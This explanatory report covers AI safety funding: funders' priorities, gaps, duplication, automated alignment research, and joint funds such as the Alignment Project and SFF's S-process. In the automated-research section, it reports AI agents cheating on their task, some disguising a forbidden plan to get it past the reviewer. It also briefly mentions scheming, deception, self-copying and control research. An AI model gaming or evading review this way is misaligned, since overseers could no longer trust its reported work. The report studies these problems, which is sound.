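Funders should decide how much evidence to ask for based on what the money will buy. Before spending £100 million on a laboratory or a specific defence, a government should want good evidence that the threat exists. For a $200,000 study, the researchers should only need to say what result would make them less worried. Coefficient's grant to RAND meets that test. RAND's reassuring answer about biological attacks was useful because nobody had yet demonstrated the risk.

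### What funders mean by "security" and "resilience"

Almost every funder in the table could say that it supports security and resilience. They would not all mean the same thing.

In AI Forge, the AI system itself has to be resilient. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, a university notice about the programme, describes AI that keeps its integrity and performance while a thinking adversary attacks it. The AI Security Institute uses "societal resilience" for its work on risks that emerge as AI spreads and interacts with the economy and society, so hospitals, banks and power grids have to be resilient. The OpenAI Foundation also applies the term to society, but includes outbreak detection and research on young people.

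HM Treasury uses "resilience" in two senses in one announcement. It wants infrastructure, public services and businesses to be resilient to cyber and biological threats. It also says that depending less on other countries will strengthen Britain's "security and resilience", and the plan includes money for chip design in Edinburgh. That may be a sound investment, and it would matter if a foreign supplier cut Britain off, but designing chips in Britain does not make AI models harder for criminals to misuse.

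"Security" has been a more stable term, at least in Britain. In 2025, after AISI changed its name, its agenda still included alignment, control and AI's influence on human opinions, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*.

People disagreed about how much the US institute's 2025 change of name meant. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented it as continuing the institute's core mission, while IFP saw a shift towards national security and foreign developments. Both are partly right, because the centre kept testing models for dangerous capabilities but also took on work that has little to do with safety, such as resisting foreign regulation.

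Vague wording lets a minister, a general and an alignment researcher support the same programme without first agreeing on what they fear. Often they don't need to agree, because the same experiments can serve different aims. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of a single research group. Coefficient looks for neglected ways to prevent a catastrophe, Schmidt Sciences wants good academic science, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants humanity to survive.

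These differences matter when funders can't pay for everything. Suppose they received proposals for a test that detects when a model is hiding its aims, a British replacement for a foreign chip, and a plan for keeping hospitals open when an AI system fails. All three could fairly be described as improving security and resilience. Judging by what each funder has supported, AI Forge would be most interested in the test, the Treasury in the chip, and AISI's systemic safety programme in the hospital plan. A researcher can learn more about a funder by asking which of the three it would reject than by asking how it defines resilience.

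## What does the combined spending miss, and what does it pay for twice?

A gap in AI safety funding is work of high marginal value that nobody is about to fund. A small budget doesn't prove there is a gap. If only two people in the world can do a certain kind of proof and both already have salaries, another $5 million would achieve little. A well-funded field can still have a gap if the next grant there would do more good than the grants funders are making elsewhere.

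Budgets are also changing too fast to be a good guide, and a gap identified in 2024 may no longer exist. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation together gave $490 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1.7 billion in 2026. The 2026 figures are forecasts, and regranted money may be counted twice. But if giving does grow to about three and a half times its 2025 level, and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 will do less than a third as much good as one in 2025.

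### Why a gap stays open

Some gaps stay open because the work lacks something besides money.

| Cause | Example | What the work lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No funder has the mandate | Harm that arises when several companies' AI agents interact | A body responsible for the problem |
| No capable team applies | Technology for verifying an AI treaty | A founder |
| The work needs access that only companies can give | Studies of how AI products affect their users | Usage data |
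| The findings would embarrass the likely payer | A test that the payer's own model might fail | A payer with no product to protect |

The best evidence of a shortage of teams is Coefficient's list of projects that rarely attract good applications. Besides treaty verification, it includes ways for companies and countries to defuse a crisis, better specifications of how models should behave, a more reliable system for reporting AI incidents, and policy work in countries that few funders reach. Some of these gaps have causes besides a shortage of teams. Coefficient wants tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in ordinary use, for instance, but even a capable founder would probably need data from the companies. The list is also one funder's opinion, and good teams may exist that have never applied to Coefficient.

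Embarrassment is the hardest cause to prove, because companies rarely explain why they didn't do a study. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at companies' incentives instead. They considered "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately train to show a fault such as deception in order to test remedies. A company that does this work may invite regulation, and a court may be more likely to find it negligent later because it knew of the danger. They also warned that companies have a reason to design safety tests that their own models will pass. But Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms, so these incentives don't always decide what a company studies.

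Little may be published on a problem because researchers lack access or because the findings would embarrass a company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed products, such as persuasion, misinformation, invented facts, or medical and financial uses. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives discourage companies from studying these problems openly.

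The figure for universities was only 6%, though. If embarrassment were the main cause, academics should have published far more than the companies, since they have no product to protect. The small difference suggests that lack of data matters more. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and academics can't study those records unless the companies share them. The evidence is limited because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and because companies may do similar research without publishing it.

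### How experts rank the research

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to find out where more money would do the most good. Between December 2024 and March 2025, it invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). Only 53 rated any, and most of them rated just a few areas they knew well.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about an area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages, for a maximum score of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three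 ratings on both statements.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
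| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The bottom three areas all concern the mathematics of how neural networks learn. The broad preference for practical testing over theory is probably real, since it appears across many areas, but the exact ranks mean very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to third.

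The scores also can't identify gaps by themselves, because nobody asked respondents who else was likely to pay. Tests for biological and cyber dangers came second and fifth, and the British and American institutes run both kinds. O'Brien and colleagues still considered this kind of testing underfunded in May 2025, but several funders have expanded since then.

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution looks odd beside these results, because it backed work that few of these experts would have put first. Resolution works on learning theory, which did badly in the survey, and on debate, which came 32nd. The survey doesn't show that the grant was a mistake, though, since a question about $10 million over two years puts long-term theory at a disadvantage.

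### Comparing grants with papers

Delaney and colleagues, from the same think tank, sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. None was mainly about the safety of interacting AI systems or about controlling a model that might be misaligned.

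The emphasis on human feedback fits the economic argument about reliability, because training with it makes models more helpful to customers. Delaney and colleagues predicted that three areas would progress slowly without outside money: model organisms, interacting AI systems, and "safety by design", which includes attempts to prove that a system is safe. All three have since attracted funding. For example, Anthropic's fellowship covers demonstrations of misalignment, and Resolution hopes to prove guarantees about training.

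A 2026 dataset of 323 events in AI safety since 2005 compares the grants for each research area with the number of papers about it. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its $1 million in grants would predict at the field's average rate. Most of this gap probably arises because the dataset assigns about $84 million of grants to no particular research area and leaves out what companies spend on their own interpretability teams.

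The dataset has the opposite problem with evaluations, to which it assigns about $97 million. Nearly four fifths of that goes to public bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. That share includes the whole five-year budget of Canada's institute, which also does other research. A better comparison would split each institute's budget by project. Even then, a low ratio of money to papers wouldn't show that the next paper was worth funding.

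### Which gaps are still open?

Interactions among AI systems used to be a clear gap. AI agents from different companies might collude on prices, or set off a market crash that none of their developers intended. It could be hard to tell which company was to blame, which gives each company less reason to study the problem. Every multi-agent area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked in the top 30.

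In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million for such research from funders including Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, projects could last up to two years and cost up to $1 million each. The funders ask whether "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes a commercial solution unlikely. That is a good test because companies already have reason to make their own agents work well together.

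This call offers $10 million over the same period as in the survey, but the money has to cover all the areas, whereas respondents considered $10 million for each. Multi-agent safety could still use more money, but funders no longer ignore it.

"Societal harm" is too broad a category to be useful in identifying what the spending misses. Britain and several companies now fund research on jobs and the economy. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient has also offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Coefficient's call excludes the development of new AI tools for health, so the money should go to work on AI's effects.

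The effects of deployed products on their users are a better candidate for a gap in the spending, because a grant can't buy the usage data needed to study them. Another is technical work on preventing AI from concentrating power. O'Brien and colleagues had to leave this work out of their ranking, along with every area under fairness, privacy and ethics, because too few people rated these areas. Among respondents who gave their background, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy, so the missing scores reflect who answered more than the value of the research.

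Work outside a few countries has also attracted money in some places. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a funding call the Astralis Foundation ran with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. These countries might, for example, supply independent evaluators or neutral parties to check an agreement. The call addresses one item on Coefficient's list.

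Astralis wants a wider range of democratic countries to shape AI, and its call is likely to do more for Canada or South Korea than for the poorest countries. Governments mostly fund researchers at home, although AISI's Challenge Fund accepts applicants from abroad. Technical safety research in poor countries therefore still seems to be a funding gap, mainly because no government is responsible for paying for it.

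AI welfare falls outside this report's definition of AI safety, but people often describe it as a neglected related field. Longview Philanthropy ran a call for work on the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems that closed on 24 July 2026. It expected typical grants to be between $50,000 and $2 million, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field, says that Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor, appears open to supporting such work again. The field can no longer be called unfunded, but whether it needs much more money depends on how likely it is that AI systems can suffer, which a comparison of budgets can't settle.

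The security of the AI developers themselves is the strongest remaining candidate for something the combined spending misses. Survey respondents rated access control 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. They saw similar gaps between importance and tractability for protecting model weights and for stopping a model from copying itself to another computer. Coefficient's list also includes software for developing AI inside a secure computing environment and for detecting and blocking the theft of weights.

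Companies already protect their model weights, because a thief could sell them to a rival. But their incentive is too weak, since much of the damage from attacks using a stolen model would fall on other people. Britain's new cyber money is mainly for infrastructure and businesses, so it doesn't clearly solve this problem. O'Brien and colleagues think securing weights probably needs larger programmes that last several years. A £200,000 grant from AISI's Challenge Fund would pay for a study, but not for rebuilding a company's training systems. Experts disagreed sharply about data-centre security, so a funder should ask for a detailed plan before paying for a large programme.

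### Where funders overlap

When two funders pay for work on the same problem, the overlap is wasteful only if the second project adds little to what the first would have found.

The overlap is most visible in capability evaluations. In 2026, AISI and its American counterpart both assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Companies also test their own models and pay outside evaluators to test them. Some repetition is justified because governments need their own results and two governments may notice different problems, but it is harder to justify giving the same model another test with much the same questions.

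Interpretability has an unusually wide range of supporters, including DARPA, NSF, UKRI, Coefficient and Anthropic. The survey suggests that duplication is more likely in "feature and circuit analysis", which traces how parts of a network compute things. Respondents ranked it 60th, compared with 13th for "validating and applying interpretability methods", and disagreed about it more than about almost any other area. Another study of circuits in a small model may therefore be worth less than an independent check of whether existing methods work.

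Much of the spending on cyber and biological misuse pays for different protections, even though it looks repetitive. Pathogen detection, tests of AI models and formally verified software protect people at different stages of an attack, so a country could reasonably pay for all three. Duplication is more likely among tests of whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. Evaluators have good reason to keep their questions secret, but this makes it hard for a funder to find out that another group has already written much the same test.

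Fellowships probably draw on many of the same applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own, and Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects projects from four others: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Competition for the same people doesn't necessarily waste places. If two programmes with 50 places each make offers to the same 30 people, each person accepts one offer and the programmes fill their remaining places from further down their lists, so they still train 100 people.

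The larger problem is that several programmes can count the same person. Suppose someone completes three fellowships and then takes a safety job. Each programme can report a success, so a funder who added up their results would count three new researchers instead of one. Programmes could avoid this by reporting how many of their fellows had already completed another fellowship.

Several funders can support the same organisation without paying for the same work twice. FAR.AI, a research group that Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) all support, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists its plans for the money, which are to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a team on technical questions in AI governance, support at least 20 fellows a year, and hold three alignment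 workshops a year instead of two. If one funder pays for ten researchers and another pays for ten more, FAR.AI has 20 researchers. The funders would be duplicating work only if the new researchers repeated what someone else was already doing well.

Having several funders also helps FAR.AI survive the loss of one, but funders can run short of money at the same time. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the donors behind SFF and Coefficient, both depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in AI shares could reduce two of FAR.AI's main sources of income at once.

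### When is a second attempt worth paying for?

Suppose a research project has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If a funder pays for a second project with the same chance, and the two are fully independent, both fail 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%.

If the same flaw would make both projects fail, the second doesn't raise the chance of success. For example, two teams might both rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal its aims. They would succeed or fail together, depending on whether that reasoning is accurate, so the chance of success stays at 30%.

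Real projects usually fall between these cases. Suppose the teams share an assumption that has a 40% chance of being false, in which case both fail. If the assumption is true, each team has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. Each project still has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 45%.

The funder could instead spend the money on a different problem, where a first project also has a 30% chance of success. The last column below shows how many times as valuable as the other problem the original must be for a second attempt at it to be the better choice.

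| Relation between the two projects | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain from the second project | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51% | 21 points | More than 1.4 times |
| 40% chance of a shared flaw | 45% | 15 points | More than 2 times |
| Same flaw decides both | 30% | None | No value is enough |

Funding a second team to work on the same problem can be a good use of money, but only if the problem is important and the teams' approaches differ. Teams at different universities may still use the same data, model and untested assumption. A funder can check this before paying by asking each team what discovery would make its approach fail. If both give the same answer, the second grant should probably go elsewhere.

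Safety tests need a different calculation because their main danger is false reassurance. If two independent tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, both still miss it 20% of the time, and the second test may make officials more confident without making anyone safer. This is a good reason to pay for a second evaluator that uses different methods rather than for another run of the same benchmark.

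### What automated research changes

AI agents can now make many attempts at some safety problems very cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to reduce in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

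Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. It could then read what the other agents had tried and try again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

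On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had not been working towards. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents did better on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

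An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. These figures leave out the computing needed to train the models and the human work of choosing and checking the benchmarks.

The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't see a result and try again, whereas the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents, employs or funds two of the three people who ran the study. But even if the agents' ideas are no better than people's, a funder can now buy many more attempts for the same money.

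In one experiment, an AI agent took about 60 hours to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Results like this lower the marginal value of paying people to invent fixes for faults that already have good benchmarks. Foundations should be especially reluctant to fund this work, because companies have commercial reasons to fix many of these faults themselves.

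Good benchmarks become more valuable, because one benchmark can now guide hundreds of cheap attempts. They also have to be varied, because when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other situations. And an agent has no benchmark to work towards if nobody has discovered the fault yet. A grant to find new kinds of failure and turn them into reliable tests may therefore do more good than it would have two years ago.

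More agents don't necessarily mean more independent attempts. Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those for reducing power-seeking, 95% used closely related forms of preference training. Ten teams using such similar methods could easily share a flaw. But when Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the agents achieved 17% of the possible improvement, down from 23%, though this was a single trial. A funder could let agents share results within a team and pay for a second team that has to use a different method.

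Checking also becomes more important. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases were harmless, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by luck, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), co-written by Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, describes a danger that would exist even without cheating. Much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check, so people and agents could miss the same mistake and wrongly conclude that a model was safe. Funding for independent human checks, and for theory that could expose such mistakes, may therefore become more valuable as automated research gets cheaper.

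AI agents will do little to close some of the remaining gaps. An agent can analyse usage data, but it can't make a company release them. It could write software for verifying a treaty, but governments would still have to agree to let inspectors use it.

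## How could funders coordinate, and what has joint funding shown?

Even when funders agree that a project is worth paying for, each may hold back because it expects another to pay, or they may unknowingly pay for the same thing. Since 2023, several groups of funders have tried to avoid these problems by choosing grants together.

### The waiting game

Suppose a project costs $2 million, and two foundations, A and B, each think it would do as much good as $3 million of their other grants. A second $2 million would add nothing. The table shows each foundation's gain, in millions of dollars, after subtracting what it pays.

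| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A gains 1, B gains 3 |
| **A waits** | A gains 3, B gains 1 | Neither gains anything |

Each foundation would rather the other paid. But if Foundation A is sure that Foundation B will wait, A should pay, because a gain of $1 million is better than nothing. The problem arises when neither knows what the other will do.

A gains $1 million if it pays, whether or not B does. If A waits, it gains $3 million if B pays and nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth $3p million on average, where p is the probability that B pays. The two choices are equally good when p is 1/3. If both foundations pay with that probability, there is a 44% chance (2/3 × 2/3) that neither pays and a project they both want gets no money, and an 11% chance (1/3 × 1/3) that both pay.

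If the foundations talk first and agree to pay $1 million each, both gain $2 million. This is harder for real funders because they may not know who else is considering a project, and each has a reason to play down its interest so that others will pay more.

A rule meant to prevent waste can make funders more likely to wait for one another. The AI Security Institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that would not happen without its money. The rule is sensible for one funder, but if every funder applied it strictly, three funders could all like a project and all reject it, because each could say that the other two might fund it.

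### Crowding out

Crowding out happens when one funder's money leads another to give less to the same work. Suppose a foundation thinks an alignment laboratory should have $3 million and plans to provide all of it. A government then gives the laboratory $1 million. If the foundation cares only about the laboratory's total budget, it cuts its own gift to $2 million, and the laboratory still gets $3 million. In the simplest economic model of a public good, donors cut their gifts by a dollar for each dollar that others give.

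The government's money still frees $1 million for the foundation to spend on something else. If the foundation funds another alignment project, the field gains as much as the government intended. But some foundations also fund other causes, as Coefficient Giving does with malaria nets. A government that announced funding for alignment research might then in effect have paid for nets, even if that could be a good use of the money.

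When one funder gives more, other donors don't usually cut back by the full amount. The economist James Andreoni argued that people also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, which they can't get from somebody else's grant. A foundation that wants credit for a laboratory's discoveries has a similar reason to keep paying. A grant can also attract money if other funders take it as a sign that specialists have checked the work.

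### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the main test so far of whether governments, companies and philanthropies can fund alignment research together. The UK's AI Security Institute launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and introductions to private investors for those who wanted to start a company.

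The fund supports work on two questions, which AISI sets out in *Our priority research areas*. The first, control, is how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security even if they try. The second, alignment, is how to design systems that don't try to do such things.

| | Joined at the launch in July 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public and research bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, UKRI, ARIA | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
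| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

The partners gave different reasons for joining. Schmidt Sciences called alignment a great scientific challenge, Amazon talked about trust in its customers' AI, and ARIA hoped for mathematical assurances that would complement its own programme. They could fund the same research without agreeing on which reason mattered most. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, is not one of the partners.

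The fund was already large for this kind of work when it launched. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the new fund at about $20 million and Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. The $12 million is a narrow count, since Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gives its own figure for all its technical safety grants that year as $46 million.

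By February 2026 the total had risen to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21%. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would pay for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. This is a good way for a company to contribute because it leaves the company little room to steer the research. It also makes the money less likely to crowd out other funding, since those proposals were still waiting for money.

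The numbers from the first round come from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*:

- More than 800 applications arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
- AISI shortlisted 101 of them for full proposals.
- It funded 60.

The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%. The first cut removed about 87% of applicants, and 59% of those shortlisted got a grant. The £27 million averages £450,000 across the 60 grants, but the average in cash is probably lower, because some of the £27 million may be computing credits. If £5 million of it was credits, the cash would average about £367,000.

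The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* made the first stage of selection the quickest, with one week between the deadline for outline proposals and the shortlist. If AISI kept to this timetable, staff assessed more than 100 outlines a day, each with a problem statement of up to 500 words, for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, before a panel that excluded the sponsors assessed them. This later stage received most of the care, and most of the shortlisted teams succeeded.

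The guidance also let each partner score proposals by its own criteria, so the fund is less pooled than it looks from its single total. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that two of its researchers were among four in Canada whose projects won support through CIFAR's own safety programme as part of the Alignment Project. This arrangement seems to combine joint selection with separate budgets, which suits governments because they often have to spend research money at home. But the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports applicants from 42 countries and grantees in only eight, and the arrangement may help to explain that gap.

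Joint selection also saves researchers time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, points out that if 300 people each spend a day applying for a single one-year fellowship, the applications use up more research time than the fellowship funds. If an outline for the Alignment Project took three days and a full proposal another 15, applicants would have spent about 3,900 days in total, or 18 years of work. At £100,000 for a year of a researcher's time, £27 million funds 270 years, so applying would have taken about 7% as much time as the research, which is acceptable. If the same teams had written separate applications to four of the partners, the figure could have been over a quarter.

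The grants covered an unusually wide range of subjects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

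Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, as does Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, but separate expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals, so the two men may not have had a say in any particular grant. Advisers without such connections would be hard to find in a small field. AISI could address concerns about conflicts of interest by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

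In February 2026 AISI expected to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. AISI gave no reason in that notice. Researchers who had planned their year around the second round had to look elsewhere, which is a drawback of replacing several separate calls with a single large one. It is too early to judge the research itself, but the first round shows that a joint fund can nearly double its money within seven months and attract far more applicants than it can support.

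### Two earlier joint funds

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. Its second group of grants, worth more than $5 million, went to 11 organisations chosen from over 100 proposals. Among the recipients, Apollo Research is developing monitors that detect scheming by an AI agent from its actions alone. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI, and the University of Toronto is studying whether punishment keeps groups of AI agents in order.

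The fund's manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the four companies' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. The fund has shrunk mainly because its founders gave it a fixed sum, much of which it has spent. Losing the outside manager affects the fund's independence more than the shrinkage does, because an industry body now runs a fund whose grantees test its members' products. Founders of a joint fund could avoid this by naming a backup independent manager at the start.

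The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It planned to award about $20 million and announced the first $10.9 million of grants to university teams that October. The programme's call excluded proposals that would improve safety only as a by-product of better ordinary performance. That condition addressed a weakness of most science funding, where work on "reliable AI" can turn out to be work on more capable AI. NSF stopped taking proposals after a second deadline in early 2024. The fixed budget is enough to explain why the calls ended, but not why the partners didn't set up a successor. NSF's next joint programme in this area, AI Forge, has a military partner instead of a philanthropic one.

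Low success rates also occur outside AI safety. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders in another small field concerned with catastrophe, received nearly 500 applications for its first open call, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

| Joint fund and round | Applications | Grants | Success rate | Average grant |
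|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% | About £450,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, second group | Over 100 | 11 | At most 11% | Over $450,000 |
| Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, first call | Nearly 500 | 12 | About 2.4% | About $453,000 |

A low success rate can mean that many good projects went unfunded, or that a well-known open call attracted many weak ones. The Alignment Project's shortlist is more informative than its success rate, because it shows that AISI thought at least 101 proposals deserved a closer look.

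### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides a donor's money by combining the judgements of several evaluators, rather than by coordinating the budgets of institutions. Its S-process, short for "simulation process", doesn't require the evaluators to agree. Each one states the value of giving each applicant a little more money, and an algorithm then spends on behalf of each evaluator in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

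Suppose a donor has $600,000, two evaluators called Ana and Ben, and three applicants. Each evaluator scores each applicant's first, second and third $100,000 of funding, whoever provides it.

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Theory group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 5 |
| Training course | 7, 3, 1 | 6, 3, 1 |

The donor trusts them equally, so each directs $300,000. They take turns, and on each turn the algorithm gives $100,000 to whatever that evaluator now values most:

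1. For Ana, the monitoring tool (10).
2. For Ben, the theory group (9).
3. For Ana, the training course (7), which now beats a second payment to the monitoring tool (6).
4. For Ben, the theory group again (8).
5. For Ana, the monitoring tool again (6).
6. For Ben, the theory group a third time (5), since the course already has its first $100,000 and he scores the second at only 3.

The theory group gets $300,000, the monitoring tool $200,000 and the course $100,000. A committee that funded only what both members liked would have given the theory group nothing. If the algorithm had averaged the two sets of scores, each applicant would have received $200,000.

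This result is only a simulation. The evaluators discuss it, change their scores if someone persuades them, and run it again. The donor can also change how much to trust each evaluator. For example, if Ana directs $400,000 and Ben $200,000, $100,000 moves from the theory group to the training course. At the end, the donor can adjust any grant or make one that no evaluator recommended.

SFF designed the system to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million through twelve evaluators in three groups, plus a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's scores. One group recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while another recommended $46,000. For SecureDNA, a Swiss nonprofit that screens DNA orders, the first group recommended $77,000 and the second $1,423,000.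 Some of these gaps reflect disagreement. But an evaluator also has no reason to give more once others have covered an applicant's needs, so a small sum doesn't always mean a low opinion.

That feature brings back the waiting game in a smaller form. Suppose Ana guesses that Ben likes the training course and pretends to think it is worthless. The algorithm then spends all three of her turns on the monitoring tool. On his last turn, Ben pays for the course because he scores it at 6, compared with 5 for a third payment to the theory group. The value of the outcome rises from 23 to 25 by Ana's true scores, but falls from 34 to 30 by Ben's. Evaluators would find it harder to misreport their scores like this if they explained them to one another, which is a practical reason for the discussions.

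SFF also coordinated with Lightspeed Grants in late 2023, when the two funds had similar applicants and the same main donor, Jaan Tallinn. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF's evaluators took those as given when they made their own recommendations. This let the funds avoid paying an applicant twice without merging or agreeing on a strategy.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which opened in summer 2026, offers a version of the S-process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, started it. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with another round every three months. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants.

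Each funder lists projects in the order it would fund them, and can also list evaluators if it prefers to rely on their judgement. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $5 million would give a project up to $100,000 and a funder with $2 million would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the larger funder pays about $71,000 and the smaller about $29,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone, because only it would give the project more than $100,000.

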